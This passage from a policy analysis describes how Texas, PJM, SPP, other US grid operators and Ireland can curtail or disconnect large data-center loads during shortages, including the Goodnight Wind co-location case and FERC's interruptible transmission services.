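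The commission's proposed rule for the service, 25.521, caps offers at $5,000 per megawatt-hour and includes a figure of $54 million a year. At the capped price, that sum would buy 10,800 megawatt-hours, enough to keep 1,000 MW of load off the grid for nearly 11 hours. That would help on one or two evenings when supply is tight, but it would have covered the 20,000 MW of firm load shed in February 2021 for only about half an hour. The Act sets no deadline for starting the service.

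### Data centers beside existing power plants

A developer can avoid years of waiting for new lines by putting a data center next to a power plant that is already connected to the grid. Under an arrangement called net metering, the two share a meter that records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. But the rest of the grid loses some or all of the power it had relied on from that plant.

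Section 39.169 requires the owner of an existing plant to notify ERCOT before entering such an arrangement with a new large load. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects once it has the information it needs. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. If it misses the deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

The one compulsory condition is that a plant that offered "dispatchable" capacity to the grid before must be able to offer at least as much afterwards, when ERCOT asks for it ahead of an expected emergency. The commission may add other conditions, such as requiring the data center to reduce its load during certain events. Dispatchable normally means that an operator can turn the plant up on demand, which isn't possible with a wind farm. Whether a data center paired with a wind farm must curtail therefore seems to be up to the commission.

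The statute does not specify how fast or how far a site must curtail. The commission set those terms in its rulemaking on these arrangements, which produced rule 25.205, according to *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. Under the standard conditions it describes, a co-located site must be able to curtail fully within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT, and is not compensated for doing so.

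According to White & Case, the rule can also make the parties liable for the cost if co-location causes a shared transmission asset to carry at least 25% less power than expected, so that other customers don't pay for the unused capacity.

### The Goodnight Wind case

The commission first applied these powers at Goodnight, a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, planned two of them behind the wind farm's single grid connection. In April 2026, the commission voted 5 to 0 to approve the first, of 265 MW. Webb (2026), in *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*, reported that regulators expected to be able to interrupt the data center's supply in an emergency with an hour's notice or less. The approval order required it to curtail within 30 minutes.

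The dispute was over the second site, a 260 MW project that Crusoe was developing with Google. ERCOT recommended approval if this site, like the first, could curtail fully within 30 minutes. Together, the two sites would have to curtail 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce.

Crusoe, the wind farm, and Ensign Infrastructure, which had taken over as the customer, called this double-counting. They argued that section 39.169 exists to make up for the generating capacity that an arrangement takes off the grid. The first data center had already promised to give back 265.5 MW, the wind farm's entire capacity. In their view, the commission had no authority to go further and control every load at the site.

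The commission answered that the second data center would use up the benefit of cutting power to the first. The table illustrates this, assuming strong wind and each data center either at full power or off.

| Data centers running | Flow at the shared grid connection |
|---|---|
| Both | 259.5 MW from the grid |
| Second only | 5.5 MW to the grid |
| Neither | 265.5 MW to the grid |

If only the first data center shuts down, nearly all the wind farm's output goes to the one next door. The commission held that the condition is meant to make the existing plant's full capacity available to the grid in an emergency, and only the scenario in the last row does that.

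The developers had a better argument than this answer suggests. If the second data center had connected directly to the grid a few miles away, the wind farm would send out 265.5 MW, the data center would draw 260 MW, and the grid would gain a net 5.5 MW, as in the middle row. Despite this identical effect on the grid, a directly connected site would not have to shut down within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction. It would instead face the load-shed protocol and perhaps an order to use its generators.

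ERCOT argued that developers could put very large computing loads behind a small generator and offer to curtail only as much as the generator produced. For example, a 1,000 MW campus behind a 100 MW wind farm would keep 900 MW running through an emergency, and the wind farm would have served mainly to get the campus onto the grid. ERCOT said it was handling more than 233,000 MW of pending requests from large loads, so it had reason to worry about what the first case would allow later projects to do.

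The order also gives ERCOT a more dependable resource than wind, because shutting down both data centers improves the grid's balance by 525 MW whether or not the wind is blowing. The grid has to supply any power that the turbines don't. By ERCOT's estimate of household demand, 525 MW is enough for about 131,000 homes. A condition tied strictly to the wind farm's capacity would have given ERCOT half as much.

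Crusoe also objected that shutting down in 30 minutes would damage equipment, cause failures across clusters of servers and possibly lose data. According to White & Case, the commission replied that the grid's needs take priority and that the developers had accepted such risks in return for a faster connection. That reasoning applies even if the damage is real. The objection about data loss looks weak for AI training runs that can resume from a saved snapshot. Wear on hardware from repeated shutdowns is harder to dismiss, and it would depend on how often ERCOT gave the order.

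The decision rests mainly on that bargain. A company can connect quickly through an existing plant if it agrees to stop drawing power when told to, or it can wait for an ordinary connection.

### What the Goodnight order requires

The commission issued its order in late July 2026. The second data center must take its whole load off the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, and Utility Dive reports that this includes physically opening a breaker if necessary. The wind farm must make all its available output accessible to ERCOT. In one concession to the developers, ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", so the site can't count on getting it. The data center's operator may also commit to responding in 10 minutes.

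Neither ERCOT nor the local utility may pay the data center for reducing its load. The ban covers every demand response program and reserve service, including those unrelated to the emergency condition. Ensign argued that this favored power plants over customers and deprived ERCOT of loads it could control when the grid was under stress. The argument has some merit. A site able to drop 260 MW in half an hour would be valuable on the many days when supply is tight but there is no emergency, and it now has little financial reason to help on those days. The commission rejected Ensign's argument and treated the ability to shut down as a basic requirement for operating behind a power plant, like a safety standard.

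ERCOT will exclude the data centers' load when it calculates how much the two local cooperatives must cut during firm load shed. Otherwise, a rural cooperative could have to make huge cuts to farms and small towns because of the load of a data center that had already shut down.

The conditions attach to the physical assets and bind later owners, so selling the site doesn't remove them. This mattered at Goodnight, where the customer changed while the case was pending. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* reports that Crusoe sold the co-located portion in mid-March to Ensign, apparently a company set up only for this project. Between three and five years after the order, the wind farm and Ensign must ask the commission whether to extend, change or end the conditions.

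Under Section 39.169, only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and those in the arrangement can be parties to the case. The gas producer BKV and the group Texas Competitive Power Advocates filed arguments anyway, warning that the terms could discourage other projects. The commission's staff said the two lacked standing, and the final order did not address their arguments.

Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that this kind of project "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to power the data center without the grid for a meaningful time, and he called this an untested assumption. A data center could also pause its work for a few hours. For some AI training, that might cost less than 260 MW of rarely used generators, but a cloud provider probably can't pause because it has customers to serve.

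In the next case, Amazon wants to build a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, southwest of Fort Worth. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* gives December 12, 2026, as the commission's deadline and reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend approval with a 30-minute emergency cutoff. A nuclear plant produces power whatever the weather, so removing half of one from the grid is worse for other customers than removing a wind farm of the same size. If the commission accepts the recommendation, it will have applied the same 30-minute limit to nuclear power as to wind.

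### Connection rules and the Batch Zero options

A different rule, 25.194, covers sites that connect directly to the grid. The commission adopted it on September 18, 2026, to set the connection standards that Senate Bill 6 called for. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported that the commission had dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and extended developers' deadlines for starting up. The Act also requires these standards to make large sites disclose their backup generators, which ERCOT needs to know about before it can sensibly order a site to run them.

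In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract for connecting large loads. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* says the contract would let ERCOT and the commission's staff audit what customers disclose, and let ERCOT reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in specified circumstances. Reallocation acts more slowly than a breaker because it affects how much power the customer may draw in the future. Comments are due on December 14.

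*Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) covers a separate set of requirements, from July, on how sites behave during brief disturbances.

A large site can't connect until a study shows that the grid can serve it. ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, but each study went out of date as soon as the next developer applied, because each new site changes what the lines can carry for the others. On June 18, 2026, the commission approved a group study called Batch Zero, in which, according to Utility Dive, ERCOT assesses projects of 75 MW or more together.

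On the same day, the commission approved a faster route to connection for what ERCOT calls a Provisional Controllable Load Resource. Sharma Frank (2026), in *Texas Approves Batch Zero Rules and Speed to Power Framework (PCLR)*, describes it as a "speed to power" framework. In ERCOT's market, a controllable load is a customer whose consumption ERCOT can adjust through its dispatch system, much as it adjusts power plants' output. Because the grid doesn't have to serve a site that accepts this control in full at every hour, the site may be able to connect before all the new lines are ready.

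This applies to customers an approach that Texas has long used with power plants. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) explains that after generators connect, the state manages the congestion they cause through dispatch and prices. GridLab considers this a success for generators but leaves open whether it will work for data centers. Curtailing a wind farm loses it some sales, but curtailing a data center at the wrong moment might make it break a promise to its own customers.

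ERCOT's control over such a site would also be more routine than anything in Senate Bill 6. The three compulsory powers are for emergencies, while a dispatch system runs every day and can lower one customer's draw because a particular line is at capacity, even when Texas has plenty of power.

Developers can avoid handing over that control by accepting a firm cap on what they draw from the grid, an option White & Case describes for sites with their own generation under Batch Zero. ERCOT has less need to order cuts at these sites because they have agreed never to draw more than the lines can deliver.

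### The governor's pause

On August 3, 2026, just after the Batch Zero study began, Governor Greg Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit the data centers waiting to connect. In his letter, he complained that some had failed to answer an earlier survey about their water and power use. The audit covers those subjects and each project's ownership, funding, electricity supply and dealings with local people.

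ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to National Law Review. White & Case notes that the governor's letter did not itself change any policy or impose new requirements on developers. The practical effect came from ERCOT's control over its own approval process. No operating data center lost power, but a finished one that can't get approval to start up is in much the same position as one the utility has disconnected.

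A second pause followed on September 21, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits that data centers had requested. That pause ended after his office informed the agency on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permitting had resumed by November 16. National Law Review found no public sign, as of November 28, that the pause on grid connections had also ended, although some news stories described the return of permitting as the end of Texas's whole freeze.

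The audit's findings are still to come. ERCOT must give the commission two reports by December 10, one about which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and one about community impacts. Commissioners plan to discuss them on December 17.

ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September shows how much of the queue may be speculative. In August, the queue held more than 1,800 projects seeking over 474,000 MW, about five times the highest demand Texas has recorded. ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects, totaling 66,400 MW, in its top tier, and 158 more, totaling 127,900 MW, in a second. It excluded 373 projects, totaling 302,200 MW, from the study. The commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". But even the top tier would add nearly three-quarters of the record peak, so the problem that Senate Bill 6 addresses would remain with a much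 smaller queue.

### Sites outside these powers

The largest gap is the data centers that Texas already has. The load-shed protocol in section 39.170(a) applies only to sites connected after December 31, 2025, and the backup-generator power applies to new or expanded connections. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, from the energy policy campaign group Life:Powered, cites an estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that about 3,400 MW of data centers operate in Texas. The estimate doesn't separate old sites from new ones. But ERCOT stopped approving start-ups of large sites on August 3, so a big site had only about seven months to win approval and clearly fall under the new protocol. Most of the 3,400 MW is therefore probably exempt.

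An older site comes under the backup-generator provision if it expands past the threshold. It is less clear whether expansion also triggers the load-shed protocol, because that clause refers only to when the load was connected.

Some co-location projects don't need the commission's approval under Section 39.169. The section covers power plants that were registered on their own as of September 1, 2025, so a developer that builds a new plant and a data center together is exempt. A data center company whose parent already held a majority of the plant on January 1, 2025 is also exempt. The first exception is easy to defend because a new plant takes nothing away from the grid. The second is harder to justify on reliability grounds, since the grid loses the same megawatts whoever owned the plant beforehand.

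Some computing will run entirely off the grid, so ERCOT can't relieve a shortage by cutting its power. White & Case reports that the wider Goodnight campus includes 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction, more than three times the capacity of the wind farm. The Act's powers also apply only within the ERCOT region, which excludes El Paso and other parts of Texas that belong to neighboring grids.

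Utilities can still cut power to a site that is not subject to Senate Bill 6. They had a duty to carry out firm load shed long before 2025, and nothing in the Act protects older data centers from it. However, an older site may lack the remotely operated breaker and agreed procedure that would make it easy to select for load shed.

### Whether anyone has used them

ERCOT has probably not yet used the compulsory powers in a real emergency. Section 39.170(a) applies only during firm load shed, and the most recent firm load shed order listed in ERCOT's 2026 overview was in February 2021, four years before the Act.

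The backup-generator provision might have been used during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, but ERCOT obtained a federal order instead. The commission did not adopt the connection standards that put the Texas provision into practice until eight months later. The federal order also covered existing data centers, which the state provision mostly does not.

Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026), an entry in the research group's database of AI data centers, listed the Goodnight campus as still under construction on July 25. ERCOT's pause on start-ups began nine days later, so ERCOT probably still has no load to cut behind the wind farm.

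## Agreeing to be cut as a condition of connection outside Texas

Texas wrote its powers over large sites into a statute. Grid operators elsewhere are seeking similar powers through contracts that let a data center connect sooner or pay less in return for allowing the operator to interrupt its supply. The terms are in a tariff (the published rates and conditions of service) and a service agreement for each site. They set how much the site may draw from the grid, when the operator may lower that amount, and what the site loses if it draws more than allowed.

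Requiring customers to agree to be cut as a condition of connection is new for PJM. It told FERC that all the load on its grid takes the same firm service, called network integration transmission service, and that its systems don't distinguish between types of service.

### What the developer gets

Under network service, PJM plans the grid to carry the customer's whole demand, including later growth. If the lines are too weak, utilities must upgrade them before service starts. FERC's June 2026 order to PJM cites the power supplier Buckeye, which linked about $12 billion of transmission investment to roughly 10,000 MW of load growth, mostly from data centers, in the utility Dominion's zone. That is about $1.2 million per megawatt, or $312 million for a 260 MW site. The cost varies widely by location, and Buckeye complains that other customers end up paying it.

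A site that can use less when the lines are full may not need all of those upgrades. This was the main argument in FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), issued that December. FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable partly because co-located sites could not buy a more limited service, even if they were willing to limit their draw.

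Developers can also get faster access while upgrades are under way, and sites with large power plants of their own can pay lower annual charges, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A 500 MW campus beside a 400 MW plant, for example, could contract for 100 MW from the grid and pay for that amount instead of its full demand.

Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with FERC's June decision but wrote separately about the saving. According to Troutman Energy Report, she fears that sites taking little or no transmission service will leave other customers to pay for a grid that everyone relies on. FERC put off deciding on an extra "grid reliance" charge until it has some experience with the new services.

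### PJM's three services

FERC ordered three new services for co-located load in December 2025. On June 18, 2026, its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) settled most of their terms and opened the services to other sites with generation behind the meter.

A utility or power marketer usually signs up for these services on the data center's behalf and becomes PJM's customer. A retail customer qualifies only if its state requires the utility to offer transmission service separately or the utility does so voluntarily. This arrangement keeps FERC within its authority over transmission and out of retail service, but any penalty falls first on the intermediary. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies local cooperatives, worried that it would have to pay for a data center's misconduct. FERC answered that a data center can't force a supplier to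 take a service the supplier doesn't want.

**Firm contract demand** gives the site a fixed number of megawatts. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that the minimum term is one year and that the customer pays for the full amount whether or not the site uses it. The site has the same protection from cuts as any other firm customer up to that limit, but no right to grid power above it. If the 400 MW plant in the example fails, the campus has to cut its demand from 500 MW to 100 MW without waiting for an order. Industrial customers told FERC that many traditional large sites can't shut down that abruptly when their own generation trips.

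A customer must give 42 months' notice to leave this service, and for five years it can't move any of the load to the non-firm version. FERC wanted to stop customers from switching whenever they expected high prices in PJM's capacity auctions.

**Non-firm contract demand** lets a site reserve grid power when the lines have room. A site that plans to run entirely on its own plant must take the service at 0 MW, which gives it no contractual right to draw power. PJM wanted to offer the service only while the site's own plant was out of service. It argued that sending large amounts of power over lines not designed for the load would push them close to their limits and leave less margin for unexpected events. FERC called that speculative and required PJM to offer the service at other times too. If PJM finds the risk is real, it can hold back a bigger safety margin when it decides which requests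 to grant.

**Interim network service** is for customers that want ordinary firm service but are waiting for upgrades. PJM offers as much as it thinks it can supply reliably, and the customer moves to firm service automatically when the upgrades are finished. National Law Review notes that the customer pays the full network rate until then, but nothing for generating capacity. The main benefit to the customer is therefore an earlier start.

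| Service | Most the site may draw | When PJM may interrupt it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount | When it interrupts other firm customers | After at least a year, with 42 months' notice |
| Non-firm contract demand | The amount reserved, which can be zero | Before firm customers and before paid pre-emergency reductions, or when lines run short of capacity | With the reservation |
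| Interim network service | What PJM judges it can supply reliably | As for non-firm contract demand | Automatic move to firm service when upgrades are complete |

During a curtailment, interim customers also may not draw power from a neighboring plant that has sold its capacity to PJM, because PJM needs the plant's output for everyone else. The Texas commission used much the same reasoning at Goodnight. Enchanted Rock objected that a developer could pay to build a plant and then have its own site sit idle while PJM sent the plant's output to firm customers. FERC partly addressed this objection by exempting plants that have no interconnection service yet, or only provisional service.

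### Holding a site to its limit

All three services require equipment that keeps the site's draw within its limit. One option is a special protection scheme, which acts automatically when it detects a particular grid condition. A site that uses one needs a complete duplicate in case part of the scheme fails or is down for maintenance. The customer pays for the design studies, and PJM and the utility that owns the lines must approve the result.

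PJM also wanted sites that mix firm and non-firm service to take them over separate cables. That would make it easy to cut only the non-firm service, but FERC found that PJM hadn't justified the requirement. PJM's software could treat a single cable as firm up to the contract limit and non-firm above it.

A site that exceeds its limit for even five minutes pays a penalty. An instruction to curtail lowers the limit, so ignoring the instruction counts as exceeding the limit. The basic charge for an hour is the largest excess in megawatts, times the hourly rate for firm contract demand, times the number of five-minute intervals in which the site was over. FERC set the penalty rate at twice the normal rate.

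Suppose the normal rate were $87,600 per megawatt per year, or $10 per megawatt per hour. A site that stayed 100 MW over its limit for a full hour would owe 100 × $20 × 12, or $24,000, which is $240 for each excess megawatt-hour. That may not be enough to make a busy data center stop, since Texas regulators have proposed paying large sites up to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, about 20 times as much, to cut their use.

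Extra charges make it far more expensive for a site to exceed its limit more than once in a day, week, month or year. On the same assumptions, exceeding the limit in two different months of one year would add an annual charge of about $17.5 million, if the rate applies to the full 100 MW. The money goes to transmission customers that kept to their limits.

PJM didn't think financial penalties would be enough. It warned that many, and perhaps most, of these customers could pay the penalties and keep drawing power, which would let one site decide how much the reliability of everyone's supply was worth. It wanted to disqualify a customer after a single failure to follow an instruction. The environmental law group Earthjustice supported strict penalties, while the power company Constellation called suspension and disqualification excessive.

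FERC agreed with PJM about the fine but gave customers a second chance before termination. After a site's second failure to follow an instruction to curtail or shed load, PJM must terminate the service agreement for that site, though the supplier can keep serving its other sites. The site can still apply for ordinary network service, but that can't begin until all the necessary upgrades are finished. For a developer that accepted interruptions because those upgrades were years away, termination is a much bigger threat than the fine.

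Equipment failures carry separate penalties. If the control equipment misoperates, PJM suspends service for up to 120 days while engineers investigate, and a second misoperation ends the agreement. Holland & Knight describes PJM's November filing differently, saying the 120-day suspension follows a first failure to curtail. If that description is right, PJM has asked for a harsher rule on failures to curtail than FERC set in June.

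None of these penalties reduces demand during the emergency. If a site ignores an instruction and its control equipment doesn't act, someone has to disconnect it by opening a breaker. A group of co-location developers argued against disqualification because the utility could always disconnect a site by hand. PJM replied that cutting a large load suddenly and without coordination could set off cascading failures. FERC objected that relying on manual disconnection would shift the customer's responsibility onto the utility.

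Old Dominion also asked that utilities not be liable for any damage a site suffers when they disconnect it for breaking the rules. FERC found no demonstrated need for this. A utility facing a site that refuses to curtail would therefore have to look to its own contracts and state law for protection, which could make it hesitate at a critical moment.

### The Southwest Power Pool's version

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, started with a simpler design, in which it delivers power when it has capacity available and may curtail or interrupt service when it doesn't. FERC approved this Conditional High Impact Large Load Service (CHILLS) on June 5, 2026. It covers new or expanded sites of at least 50 MW on lines above 69,000 volts, and of at least 10 MW at lower voltages.

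The service can last up to seven years, so the customer has time to line up power plants and transmission upgrades, and a reason to do so before the deadline. PJM's interim service ends when the transmission upgrades are finished, even if the region is still short of generation. FERC had refused to let PJM keep customers on interim terms until there were enough power plants.

In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's rules for connecting large data centers. According to FERC, a site must send readings to the control room in real time and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect it remotely. Unless told otherwise, it may not raise or lower its draw by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 260 MW site takes 13 minutes to reach zero. Holland & Knight reports that PJM's November filing would require customers on its new services to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes.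 To reach zero in that time, the same site would have to reduce its draw by 52 MW a minute.

SPP punishes overuse only with financial penalties. Constellation asked FERC to impose the same approach on PJM, but FERC said regions may differ. SPP can perhaps be more lenient because its operators can disconnect a site that doesn't respond. PJM proposed monitoring and metering requirements of its own, but FERC sent them back because they lacked detail.

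### What the grid operators filed in November

On June 18, 2026, FERC also ordered PJM, SPP and the grid operators for New York, California, New England and the Midwest (MISO) to each defend their existing rules on large loads or propose changes. One of the five subjects in FERC (2026), a staff presentation on the orders, was transmission service for flexible large loads, meaning sites willing and able to limit their draw. This time FERC addressed sites connected directly to the grid as well as those beside power plants.

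According to Sharma Frank, FERC's order to MISO describes an interim service while upgrades are built, plus permanent firm and non-firm options with equipment to enforce the limits. These closely resemble the three PJM services. But FERC left each region room to design its own, and the filings reported on November 17 in Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, differ considerably. The table draws on Holland & Knight's summary.

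| Grid operator | Proposal for flexible sites |
|---|---|
| PJM | The three services ordered for co-located load, with a five-minute response |
| SPP | CHILLS, plus a service that cuts sites to zero when local prices rise |
| New York | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal service |
| MISO | Interruption tied to a price trigger, within several related filings |
| California | An interim flexible connection, with local utilities in the lead |
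| New England | A price trigger for interruption; customers wanting firm service must bring new power supply |

SPP's second service, the Price Adaptive Load Service, is the most drastic. SPP would reduce a site's load to zero whenever the local wholesale price went above $25 per megawatt-hour. Holland & Knight notes that this is well below the triggers proposed in MISO, New York and New England. Wholesale prices pass $25 often enough that a site could be off for a large part of the year, even without an emergency. Only a site that can pause its work cheaply could accept that. The service would run for one to 10 years, and only in places that need no new upgrades.

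SPP's proposed charges for upgrades give developers another reason to consider agreeing to be cut. Other customers in the region would help pay for the upgrades a new site needs, but only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A site would reach the $25 million cap at 50 MW. For a 260 MW site, the shared amount would be about $96,000 per megawatt, and the customer could be paying off the rest for up to 40 years.

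Replies to the filings are due around December 15, according to the energy research group RMI. FERC encouraged utilities outside the six regions, including those in most of the Southeast, to make similar changes but did not order them to.

### The objection to open-ended interruptions

Most of the companies arguing with PJM accept interruptible service in principle, but they complain that they can't tell how often PJM will interrupt them. Two clean energy trade groups, Advanced Energy United and the Solar Energy Industries Association, pointed out that the new services have no track record. They asked PJM to publish estimates of how often curtailments would happen and how long they would last in each part of its territory. They warned that without these estimates, customers would choose ordinary firm service.

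FERC required PJM to state in its tariff the order in which it will curtail customers, but let it leave the triggers and procedures to its manuals and the individual service agreements because operators need flexibility in an emergency. PJM must also publish an annual report on the new services, and FERC suggested that it include how often PJM curtails customers and by how much. The report will help later applicants, but the first ones will have to sign their service agreements before it is published.

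PJM's decision to leave out estimates of interruption hours seems a poor compromise. A developer deciding between batteries, generators and idle servers needs to know whether to expect 20 hours of interruptions a year or 500. PJM could publish estimates based on past conditions without promising to stick to them, so its need for flexibility doesn't justify leaving them out. The omission may also hurt PJM, since each developer that gives up and waits for firm service leaves it with one fewer site it can interrupt.

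Constellation objected to PJM curtailing interim customers because of a shortage of generation rather than transmission. FERC replied that it is fair to interrupt these customers when capacity runs out because they don't pay for generating capacity, which lowers their bills. However, they pay the same transmission rate as firm customers even though PJM can interrupt their service, so the bargain is worse for them than it first appears.

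### What a contract adds to emergency powers

A utility can already disconnect a data center during firm load shed. A contract lets the grid operator act well before that, and for smaller problems, such as one overloaded line. It also obligates the customer, which NERC's standards don't yet do. The control equipment has to be in place before service begins, so operators don't have to improvise when power runs short.

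Consent also avoids the jurisdictional objection that FERC raised in October to PJM's plan to cut new sites first. According to Power Magazine, PJM would have curtailed certain non-firm transmission service, where available, before cutting the new sites covered by the plan. A data center that volunteers for non-firm service could therefore lose power even earlier than an unwilling one would have under the rejected plan.

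These contracts are limited because they cover only the sites that sign them, and often only temporarily. A customer with interim service gets firm service as soon as its upgrades are finished, but new power lines don't relieve PJM's shortage of generating capacity. PJM could therefore lose its right to interrupt a site early while the shortage continues.

PJM may not have that right for some time. Earlier in the case, it told FERC that it couldn't start the three services until June 1, 2029, because it had to rewrite its dispatch software and fit the new customers into its capacity auctions. The March 2027 start date in its November filing covers only some of its changes, and others will follow.

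## Powers over large sites in Ireland, Britain and the European Union

Ireland cuts power to its largest sites first if it has an hour's warning of a shortage. Britain spreads the cuts evenly over everyone except a list of protected sites. European Union law lets each country decide the order of cuts. In the United States, FERC refused in October 2026 to let the grid operator PJM cut new data centers before other customers.

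| | Ireland | Britain | EU emergency code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the cut | EirGrid, the grid operator | NESO, the grid operator; ministers in a long shortage | Each country's transmission operator |
| Who loses power first | The largest sites, if there is time to warn them | The next block of customers on a rota | National plans decide |
| Can the order single out one data center? | Yes, if it ignores an instruction to curtail | Not under the rota; perhaps under ministers' powers | The code doesn't rule it out |
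| Notice to customers | 60 minutes to curtail; none for an emergency disconnection | Usually hours under the rota; possibly none in a sudden shortage | No minimum |

### Ireland's order of cuts

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator. That is more than five times their share in the United States. EirGrid, the state-owned grid operator, forecasts that their share in Ireland will reach 31% by 2034.

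EirGrid runs the transmission system, and ESB Networks runs the local networks and carries out EirGrid's instructions to cut load. In a shortage, they can first ask customers to use less voluntarily. The next step, "mandatory demand curtailment", applies only to customers connected at 110,000 volts or more, including the big data centers. Under ESB Networks' *Distribution System Operator Load Shedding Plan* (2022), which CRU approved, the instruction must state the size of the reduction, the deadline and the expected duration. Customers get at least 60 minutes to comply. In a 2024 answer to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, a minister said that the largest cut EirGrid can require is 75% and that it had issued no such instruction in the previous year.

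EirGrid's *Fault Ride Through Issue Update and Assessment of Alternative Solutions* (2026) put the average demand of data centers at this voltage at about 900 MW in May 2026. Cutting that by 75% would free about 675 MW without any home losing power. For comparison, ESB Networks must be able to disconnect up to 1,500 MW of its own customers' demand in an emergency.

If a site has enough backup generation to keep running but ignores the instruction, ESB Networks may disconnect it individually, without further notice, before disconnecting homes and shops. If several sites refuse, it can start with those that complied least. A site whose generators have failed must report this at once and may have to prove it, and ESB Networks then takes the failure into account.

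The order of cuts can reverse when a shortage is sudden. If there isn't time to give large sites 60 minutes' notice, ESB Networks may go straight to emergency load shedding, which disconnects other customers in blocks of about 50 MW and requires no notice. Irish households are therefore better protected against a forecast shortage, such as one on a windless winter evening, than against the unexpected failure of a power plant. In a long shortage, ESB Networks may also alternate between curtailing large sites and disconnecting other customers.

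ESB Networks says it puts large sites first because they reduce demand the most, fewer customers are affected, and many of the sites have generators. PJM could have given much the same reasons for its own plan. But CRU regulates the whole Irish system, so nobody could object that another regulator should have made the rule.

### Exempting sites that bring their own power

Ireland has also used its connection rules to control how many data centers it might have to curtail or disconnect. In November 2021, CRU directed EirGrid and ESB Networks to offer a data center a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider the data center's location, on-site generation and ability to reduce demand on request. CRU maintained that a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre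 connections* describes the result as a moratorium in practice.

A new policy replaced that direction for applications made from December 12, 2025. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) sets out how it works. A data center with a connection of 10 MVA or more (an MVA is roughly a megawatt here) must come with new power plants or storage, on site or on the same local part of the grid. Their capacity, after an allowance for breakdowns, must match the site's maximum draw. In CRU's example, a 30 MVA data center needs about 34.8 MW of generation. At that ratio, a 260 MVA site would need about 300 MW, although renewable projects can reduce the amount. New renewable projects in Ireland must also cover at least 80% of the site's annual demand within six years of its connection.

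In Ireland, a data center that meets the generation requirement is exempt from mandatory curtailment. Texas does the reverse, applying its load-shed protocol to new sites and exempting old ones. Ireland's exemption has a better rationale, because a site that adds as much supply as demand doesn't make a shortage worse.

The exemption works less well if the site's power plant breaks down during a shortage. The allowance for breakdowns is an average, and the data center can keep drawing its full load while older ones have to curtail. EirGrid can reduce a site's maximum draw or make its connection non-firm if the plant persistently underperforms, and it can disconnect a site that loses its generator and has no credible plan to replace it. These remedies are too slow to help much during the shortage itself. The plant's fuel supply may also be less certain, because CRU has proposed making gas supply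 interruptible for new industrial customers above a certain size, mainly data centers and power plants, with an exception for some gas-fired generators.

Few data centers will benefit from the exemption soon. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) treats greater Dublin, where most existing sites are, as fully constrained. Each new data center would need a power plant, and more plants there would push short-circuit currents further beyond what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid sees room for perhaps 150 to 300 MW around Galway, Limerick and Cork, and much of that may have to wait until the mid-2030s. Ireland already has 2,000 MW of data centers contracted under earlier rules, so the power to curtail will cover nearly all of the country's data center demand for years.

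The policy also faces a High Court challenge. The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reported in November that CRU's lawyers defended the policy by arguing that the regulator's main role is to protect security of supply. EirGrid has warned developers that they apply at their own risk while the case is pending.

### Curtailing Irish data centers without a shortage

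Since the summer of 2026, EirGrid has also had a procedure for curtailing data centers even when Ireland has plenty of electricity. Most data centers switch to their own backup power when a fault makes the voltage dip, and EirGrid estimates that some faults could remove 90% of data center demand from the grid. That demand peaked at about 1,000 MW in June, so such a fault could remove about 900 MW, the most the grid can safely lose at once.

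According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Energy update* (2026), EirGrid sent the procedure to the affected customers on June 30 and expected to start using it in July. EirGrid instructs data centers to reduce their draw so that, if their own safety equipment disconnects them from the grid, the combined loss of demand stays within the limit.

On September 22, CRU approved a longer-term rule, effective five weeks later, that requires large sites on the transmission system to stay connected through brief faults. A data center that can't comply needs a temporary exemption, which lasts 24 months under the main route and limits how much power the site may draw. According to Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026), the limit is a monthly average, with short peaks of up to 10% more allowed. A site with a limit of 100 MW could therefore draw 110 MW for a short time if it drew less at other times that month.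 Exceeding the limit breaches both the exemption and the grid code, Ireland's technical rules for everyone connected to the transmission system.

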